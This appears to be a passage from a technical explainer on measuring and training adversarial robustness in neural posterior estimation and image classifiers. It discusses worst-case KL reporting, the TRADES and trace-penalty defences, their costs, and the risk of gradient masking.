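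The same thing happens when we average the worst-case KL over test inputs, and it can be more extreme because attacks sometimes produce thousands of nats. Suppose 9,990 out of 10,000 inputs have a worst-case KL of 0.01 nats and the other ten have 5,000. The median is 0.01 nats, but the mean is 5.01, which is not close to the value for any input.

Such a mean is also unstable. If we test only 500 inputs from the same population, there is a 61% chance that none is extreme, in which case the mean is 0.01. A single extreme input raises it to 10. Two researchers could therefore test the same model and report scores that differ by a factor of 1,000.

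Quantiles are more stable and show how common the damage is. Gloeckler and colleagues plot the average divergence with bars for the 15% and 85% quantiles. Neither these quantiles nor the 99% quantile would reveal the ten extreme inputs in the example, which make up only 0.1% of the test set. It helps to also report the maximum divergence and the share of inputs above a chosen value, such as 0.5 nats. The maximum tends to rise with the number of inputs, so it is comparable only between test sets of the same size.

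Another option is to average the total variation, which can't exceed 1 for any input. Canonne's proof of the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality uses a formula that makes this easy. The total variation is the average of

max(0, 1 − q(θ|x + δ)/q(θ|x))

over parameters drawn from the clean estimate. These are the same draws and densities that the forward KL requires. Every term is between 0 and 1, so with 256 draws the standard error is at most 0.03. An attack that maximizes KL may not find the perturbation with the largest total variation, but this at least shows how much the perturbations it did find change the probabilities.

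### Comparing two models

A lower score is evidence of greater robustness only if the two measurements match in several respects.

The models should infer the same unknowns. Leaving out a parameter can lower the score without making the model any more robust.

The models should also be tested on the same inputs. At their largest tolerance, Gloeckler and colleagues plot divergences up to about 4,000 nats for the epidemic simulator but only up to 0.5 for the version on a grid. This gap is weak evidence about which network is better, because the two kinds of data determine the parameters to different degrees. With shared inputs, we can compare the models one input at a time and see whether one is more robust on almost every input or only avoids a few very large divergences.

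The tolerance and the norm have to be the same too. For small perturbations, doubling the tolerance roughly quadruples a model's score.

Finally, the attacks on both models should be equally strong, and using the same number of steps does not ensure this. A fairer comparison runs several attacks on each model, with enough steps and restarts that more computation no longer raises the score. It also reports both models' accuracy on clean inputs, in case the lower-scoring model's posterior estimates do not depend on the data.

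A report of the worst-case KL should state:

- which unknowns the distribution covers and how many there are
- the direction of the divergence and its unit (1 bit is 0.69 nats)
- the norm, the tolerance, how the tolerance compares with the noise in the data, and any limits on valid inputs
- the attack's steps, samples and restarts, and whether the final estimate used new samples
- the number of test inputs and where they came from
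- the median, upper quantiles and maximum as well as the mean, and how many values were infinite
- the result for random noise of the same size
- the change in total variation, and in the labels, means or decisions that people will use
- accuracy on clean inputs, and any evidence that the perturbed estimates were wrong

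## Training a model to keep the divergence small

A divergence that measures robustness can also become part of the training loss:

loss = error on clean data + β × sensitivity to perturbations

The weight β determines how much accuracy the training gives up for robustness. The methods below differ mainly in how they estimate the sensitivity. Some search for a damaging perturbation at every training step, which is slow. Others avoid the search by using the Fisher information.

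### Penalizing the divergence under attack

*Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* introduced virtual adversarial training, which penalizes the forward KL at the perturbation that power iteration finds. One round of power iteration was enough in its experiments, so the penalty requires at most three forward and three backward passes through the network. The weight update treats the perturbation and the clean output as fixed, so the penalty pulls the perturbed output towards the clean one and not the other way round.

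The penalty doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled data. In NPE, it could be computed on real recordings whose true parameters are unknown. For a linear regression that returns N(wᵀx, σ²), the penalty is ε²||w||²/(2σ²), which shrinks the weights as ridge regression does.

In the same paper, the average worst-case KL was nearly zero before training, because an untrained network gives almost the same probabilities for every input. According to the paper, other methods can reach a low KL by smoothing the output everywhere, which reduces accuracy.

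In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) proposed TRADES, which replaces power iteration with a longer search. They split a classifier's error under attack into its error on clean inputs and the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Counting the inputs near the boundary gives no useful gradient, so TRADES penalizes the divergence between the clean and perturbed outputs. On CIFAR-10, the search took 10 steps of projected gradient ascent per image for each weight update.

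The table shows their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with a max-norm tolerance of 0.031.

| Weight β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases accuracy under attack by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 points under attack and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, which is easier, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by only 0.25 points.

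Sometimes the task itself makes accuracy and robustness conflict. Zhang, Xing and colleagues give an example in which x lies between 0 and 1 and the correct label alternates every ε. A perfect classifier makes no errors on clean inputs, but its error under attack is 100% because an attacker can always move x into a neighbouring interval with the other label. A classifier that ignores x and always returns the same label is wrong half the time with or without an attack, and no classifier does better under attack. As β grows, TRADES approaches this constant classifier.

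### From the largest eigenvalue to the trace

For small perturbations of size ε, the worst-case KL is about ½ε²λmax, where λmax is the largest eigenvalue of the input Fisher information I(x). *Adversarial Training Reduces Information and Improves Transferability* (Terzi, Achille and colleagues, 2021) concludes that adversarial training amounts to penalizing this eigenvalue. It should then be possible to penalize λmax directly, without searching for the worst-case perturbation.

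Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue*, set out to do this for image classifiers but ended up with a different penalty. I(x) is huge for images, so they replaced it with a small matrix that describes how the log probabilities respond to changes in the class probabilities. They then replaced that matrix's largest eigenvalue with its trace, which is easier to compute and at least as large. The result is

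penalty = Σᵢ 1/pᵢ

This formula depends only on how confident the classifier is, and it is smallest when all classes are equally probable. It no longer contains any derivative with respect to the image.

With two classes the penalty equals 1/(p(1 − p)), while I(x) is proportional to p(1 − p). Lowering the penalty therefore raises λmax unless the log-odds also become less steep. In the earlier one-input example, the penalty is 5.1 for the classifier with slope 1 and about 22,000 for the one with slope 10, even though the first has the larger λmax. The penalty may help by accident here, because it discourages the saturation that makes λmax misleading.

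On MNIST, the penalty left accuracy at about 98.8%. An attack along the top eigenvector, with a Euclidean length of 6, fooled the network on less than 10% of images, but three other one-step attacks of the same length fooled it on more than 60%. For nine attacks that search for the smallest successful perturbation, the penalty made the average perturbation only 1.2 to 1.7 times as large. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the defence works best against the attack that inspired it.

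### The trace penalty for neural posterior estimation

Gloeckler and colleagues penalize the trace of the actual I(x), which does depend on how the estimate responds to the data:

loss = average of −ln q(θ|x) + β × average of trace(I(x))

Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a batch of simulated pairs and compute the ordinary NPE loss.
2. For each x in the batch, draw a few parameter values from the current estimate q(θ|x). The benchmark experiments used five.
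3. Compute the gradient of ln q(θ|x) with respect to x for each draw, square its entries and add them up. The average over the draws estimates the trace.
4. Compute how this estimate changes with the network's weights, and combine the result with those from earlier steps in a moving average.
5. Update the weights using the gradient of the NPE loss plus β times the moving average.

The trace is faster to compute than λmax because it only requires adding up squares. It doesn't require building a d × d matrix or finding its eigenvalues, which takes time proportional to d³ with standard methods.

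Estimating the trace also takes fewer draws than estimating the largest eigenvalue. Suppose I(x) has ten eigenvalues, all equal to 1. An estimate from five draws has the correct trace of 10 on average, but at most five of its eigenvalues are nonzero, so the largest averages at least 2, although the true value is 1.

The moving average works because the network changes little from one step to the next, so earlier draws remain informative. How much it reduces noise depends on whether the weight of 0.85 applies to the new estimate or to the past average. The printed formula applies it to the new estimate, which reduces the variance of the noise by only about a quarter if the draws are independent. The paper's term "momentum" suggests that 0.85 is instead the weight on the past, in which case the reduction is about 92%.

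The trace is an upper bound on λmax, so penalizing the trace also restricts directions that an attacker would not use. In a test with a Gaussian estimator on the handwritten-digit simulator, penalizing the trace lowered the KL under attack more than penalizing λmax did, but for small β all versions behaved similarly. Training took five hours with the exact eigenvalue and under two minutes with the sampled trace. That estimator outputs three means and three standard deviations, so a 6 × 6 matrix has the same largest eigenvalue as the 784 × 784 matrix I(x), and training with the exact eigenvalue may not need to take five hours.

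### Costs and results of the defences

Gloeckler and colleagues compared the trace penalty with TRADES and with ordinary adversarial training, which minimizes the loss on the true parameters at the most damaging input. TRADES and adversarial training both ran a 20-step attack on every input during training. The table gives training times averaged over the benchmark simulators, for a masked autoregressive flow and 100,000 simulations.

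| Training method | Time (seconds) | Relative to plain NPE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain NPE | 60 | 1 |
| Trace penalty | 250 | 4 |
| Adversarial training | 770 | 13 |
| TRADES | 2,790 | 47 |

TRADES is the slowest because it has to estimate a KL divergence by sampling at every step of the attack.

All three defences greatly reduced the KL divergence that attacks could cause, and by similar amounts. But in plots of individual attacked inputs, the trace penalty produced more realistic predictive simulations than the other two. Small differences between the methods mean little, because the weights and training tolerances were chosen by hand for each simulator (β for the trace penalty ranged from 0.001 to 100).

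The trace penalty also made the estimates wider. Their regions contained the true parameters more often than their stated probability implied, often even under fairly strong attacks. For the crab's neural circuit, the penalized network was underconfident even under strong perturbations. Parameters drawn from the penalized estimate reproduced the voltage traces closely, with or without an attack.

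Two simpler remedies helped little. An ensemble that averaged ten separately trained flows was about as vulnerable as a single network. Its members may have different weak spots, but an attacker can follow the gradient of their average.

Adding random noise to the training data improved robustness only slightly, if at all. The analysis by Terzi and colleagues suggests that the noise penalized the trace too weakly. Random noise of length ε causes an average KL of about ½ε² × trace/d, so training with noise resembles a trace penalty with β = ε²/2d. For the neuron simulator, with 200 readings and noise as long as the average standard deviation of the data (18.26 millivolts), β is about 0.8, compared with the 100 used in the trace penalty. This explanation doesn't fit the linear simulator, where the noise corresponds to a larger β than the penalty used.

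Classifiers show the same weakness. In the comparison by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, a network trained to give stable outputs under Gaussian noise was 94.64% accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images but 0.15% accurate under attack.

### How the penalty moves the estimate towards the prior

An estimate that ignores its input has a KL divergence of zero, so training with a large enough β must produce one. Among such estimates, the prior has the lowest NPE loss.

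The Gaussian example, with the prior N(0, 1) and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, shows the whole path. Suppose the network returns N(wx, s²). Then I(x) = w²/s², and minimizing the NPE loss plus βw²/s² gives

w = 1/(1.01 + 2β) and s² = 1 − w

This is the exact posterior for an instrument with noise variance 0.01 + 2β instead of 0.01, so the penalty has the same effect as overstating the noise in the data.

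In the next table, the tolerance is 0.1 and the clean error is the average KL from the exact posterior to the estimate.

| β | Standard deviation of the estimate | Worst-case KL (nats) | Clean error (nats) | Coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 95% |
| 0.001 | 0.11 | 0.41 | 0.008 | 96.8% |
| 0.005 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 99.4% |
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.74 | more than 99.9% |
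| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.002 | 1.72 | 99.4% |
| No limit (prior) | 1.00 | 0 | 2.31 | 95% |

Because plain NPE already minimizes the clean error, a small penalty raises that error only in proportion to β², while the worst-case KL falls in proportion to β.

With real networks, Gloeckler and colleagues found a much wider range of β over which robustness improved a lot while the average log density of the true parameters barely changed. They infer that many networks fit the simulations about equally well but differ in robustness, and that the penalty selects a robust one. This is plausible because the inputs that attacks exploit can be too rare to affect the average loss.

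In the example, plain NPE already equals the exact posterior, so it has no excess sensitivity to remove, and every reduction in KL adds some error. A trained network can first lose the sensitivity caused by its own errors, but making it more robust after that requires making it less responsive to real evidence. Consistent with this, Gloeckler and colleagues found that above a certain β, the clean error rose sharply while the KL fell only gradually.

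More simulations do not remove the extra width, as the paper's main text implies. The training algorithm averages both the NPE loss and the penalty over the simulations, so the penalty's relative weight stays the same however many there are. An appendix concludes that more simulations do remove the extra width for a linear model, but its formula sums the NPE loss while averaging the penalty, which shrinks the penalty's relative weight as the number of simulations grows.

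### Whether an estimate may be too wide

Gloeckler and colleagues cite the argument that scientists should prefer underconfident posteriors. An interval that is too narrow can lead a researcher to reject the true value, while one that is too wide still contains it. Laplante and colleagues also say that conservative posteriors are often safer, especially when simulations are scarce.

But wide estimates waste data. With β = 0.05 in the example, the network treats the noise variance as 0.11 instead of 0.01, so it would need 11 measurements to learn as much as it should from one. Gloeckler and colleagues acknowledge that systematically broad posteriors slow learning, and leave users to weigh this against robustness. Laplante and colleagues criticize several older methods for encouraging wide posteriors without limiting how uninformative they become.

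Underconfidence seems acceptable when a false exclusion would have serious consequences and the user knows that the intervals are too wide. It is harder to defend when someone combines many estimates or uses them to decide which experiment to run next, since the lost information then adds up.

### Later changes to the loss

Laplante and colleagues also want conservative posteriors, but their method, DRO-NPE (2026), addresses a shortage of simulations instead of an attacker. Training against the exact worst data distribution within a Wasserstein distance r of the simulated pairs would be slow, so in practice they minimize

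average of −ln q(θᵢ|xᵢ) + r × √(average of ||∇ ln q(θᵢ|xᵢ)||²)

The method takes the gradient with respect to both the data and the parameters at the simulated pairs, so it needs no draws from the estimate. If the estimate is accurate, the data part of the average squared gradient equals the average trace of I(x). The parameter part directly penalizes narrow estimates. In the Gaussian example without a penalty, the data part is 99 and the parameter part is 101.

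For a fixed r, training takes about 1.25 times as long as plain NPE on a GPU and twice as long on a CPU. Choosing r adds more time. On the predator–prey model with 1,024 simulations, one training run took 93 seconds, while the full procedure, with ten trial values of r and a final run, took 1,521 seconds.

Across four benchmark simulators, DRO-NPE had the best average log density overall and was usually well calibrated or conservative, except on the predator–prey model with the fewest simulations. In a cosmology problem with 900 training simulations, plain NPE was severely overconfident, and DRO-NPE came closest to the correct coverage. The link to the trace suggests that DRO-NPE would also lower the worst-case KL, but these tests used ordinary held-out simulations, so this still needs testing with attacks.

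Other researchers leave the trained network unchanged. Khoo and colleagues, who adjust the summary of the data instead, object that robustness built into training is tied to one network. *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data* changes the training loss but claims to avoid the trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The trade-off can be avoided only for the part of the sensitivity that comes from the network's errors, because if the exact posterior changes, an estimate that does not change is wrong.

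For classifiers, the 2019 form of TRADES is still in use. *SORA* (2026) proposes a faster kind of adversarial training and compares it with TRADES at the original settings of 10 attack steps and a weight of 6. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses TRADES with a weight of 5 to make networks rely less on fragile image features, and measures the effect on their performance.

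Newer variants use the KL divergence differently or replace it. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (2026) adds it to the usual classification loss when searching for the perturbation, so that the attack disrupts all the class probabilities. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) replaces it with the cosine similarity between the network's internal representations of the clean and attacked images.

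*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) uses KL to limit how unevenly training can weight its examples. It weights each example in proportion to exp(loss/τ), so examples with a higher loss get more weight. For two examples with losses of 1 and 3, the second gets 88% of the weight at τ = 1 and 55% at τ = 10. This use of KL does not limit how far the output moves, so a low training loss does not imply a low worst-case KL between clean and perturbed outputs.

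### Why the trained model needs other tests

Training against an attack can defeat the attack without making the model robust. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, trained the same classifier on CIFAR-100 repeatedly, changing only the random seed. The table compares a normal run with an unstable one. Square Attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, queries the model without using gradients.

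| Run | Clean accuracy (%) | Under PGD (%) | Under Square Attack (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 53.6 | 24.4 | 24.3 | 20.3 |
| Unstable | 55.9 | 28.7 | 12.2 | 10.4 |

Testing only with PGD would favor the unstable model, although it is about half as robust under AutoAttack. An attack that doesn't use gradients should not beat one that does, so the result suggests gradient masking. Li and colleagues also found that the unstable model's loss was very jagged around its inputs, which makes gradients unreliable for finding adversarial examples.

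Seven of ten runs were unstable at these settings, where β was 3. All ten were unstable with β = 1 and none with β = 6, so a stronger penalty was safer, at least against this failure. It also helped to add Gaussian noise to the inputs when a warning measure rose during training.

The trace penalty can fail in a similar way because it depends only on the slope at the training inputs, so a network can be flat there and steep a short distance away. Gloeckler and colleagues partly guarded against this by testing the penalized networks with a 200-step attack on the KL divergence. But that attack also follows gradients, and random noise was their only gradient-free comparison. A search that uses only the model's outputs would be a useful additional test.

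Even a truly low worst-case KL doesn't show that the posterior estimate is accurate. Good coverage doesn't show this either, because the prior also has good coverage. When Laplante and colleagues chose r by coverage error alone, their posteriors were too wide.

They propose a stricter measure, which takes the KL divergence between each region's stated probability and its probability under the exact posterior for each input, then averages the results. In the earlier example, where a model's 95% regions are too wide for half of the inputs and too narrow for the other half, the ordinary coverage error is zero but the KL measure is 0.036 nats. The KL measure is also generally positive for a model that returns the prior. Because the exact posterior is usually unavailable, they estimate a related measure of calibration from held-out simulations.

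The average log density of the true parameters on clean data is easier to compute and also shows when a model has drifted towards the prior. For attacked data, the most direct test is again a comparison with MCMC. Gloeckler and colleagues found that the trace penalty brought the estimates closer to the MCMC posteriors under attack but moved them further away on clean data. On the epidemic model, the penalized estimates moved in the same direction as the exact posterior, unlike those from plain NPE, but were still too wide.
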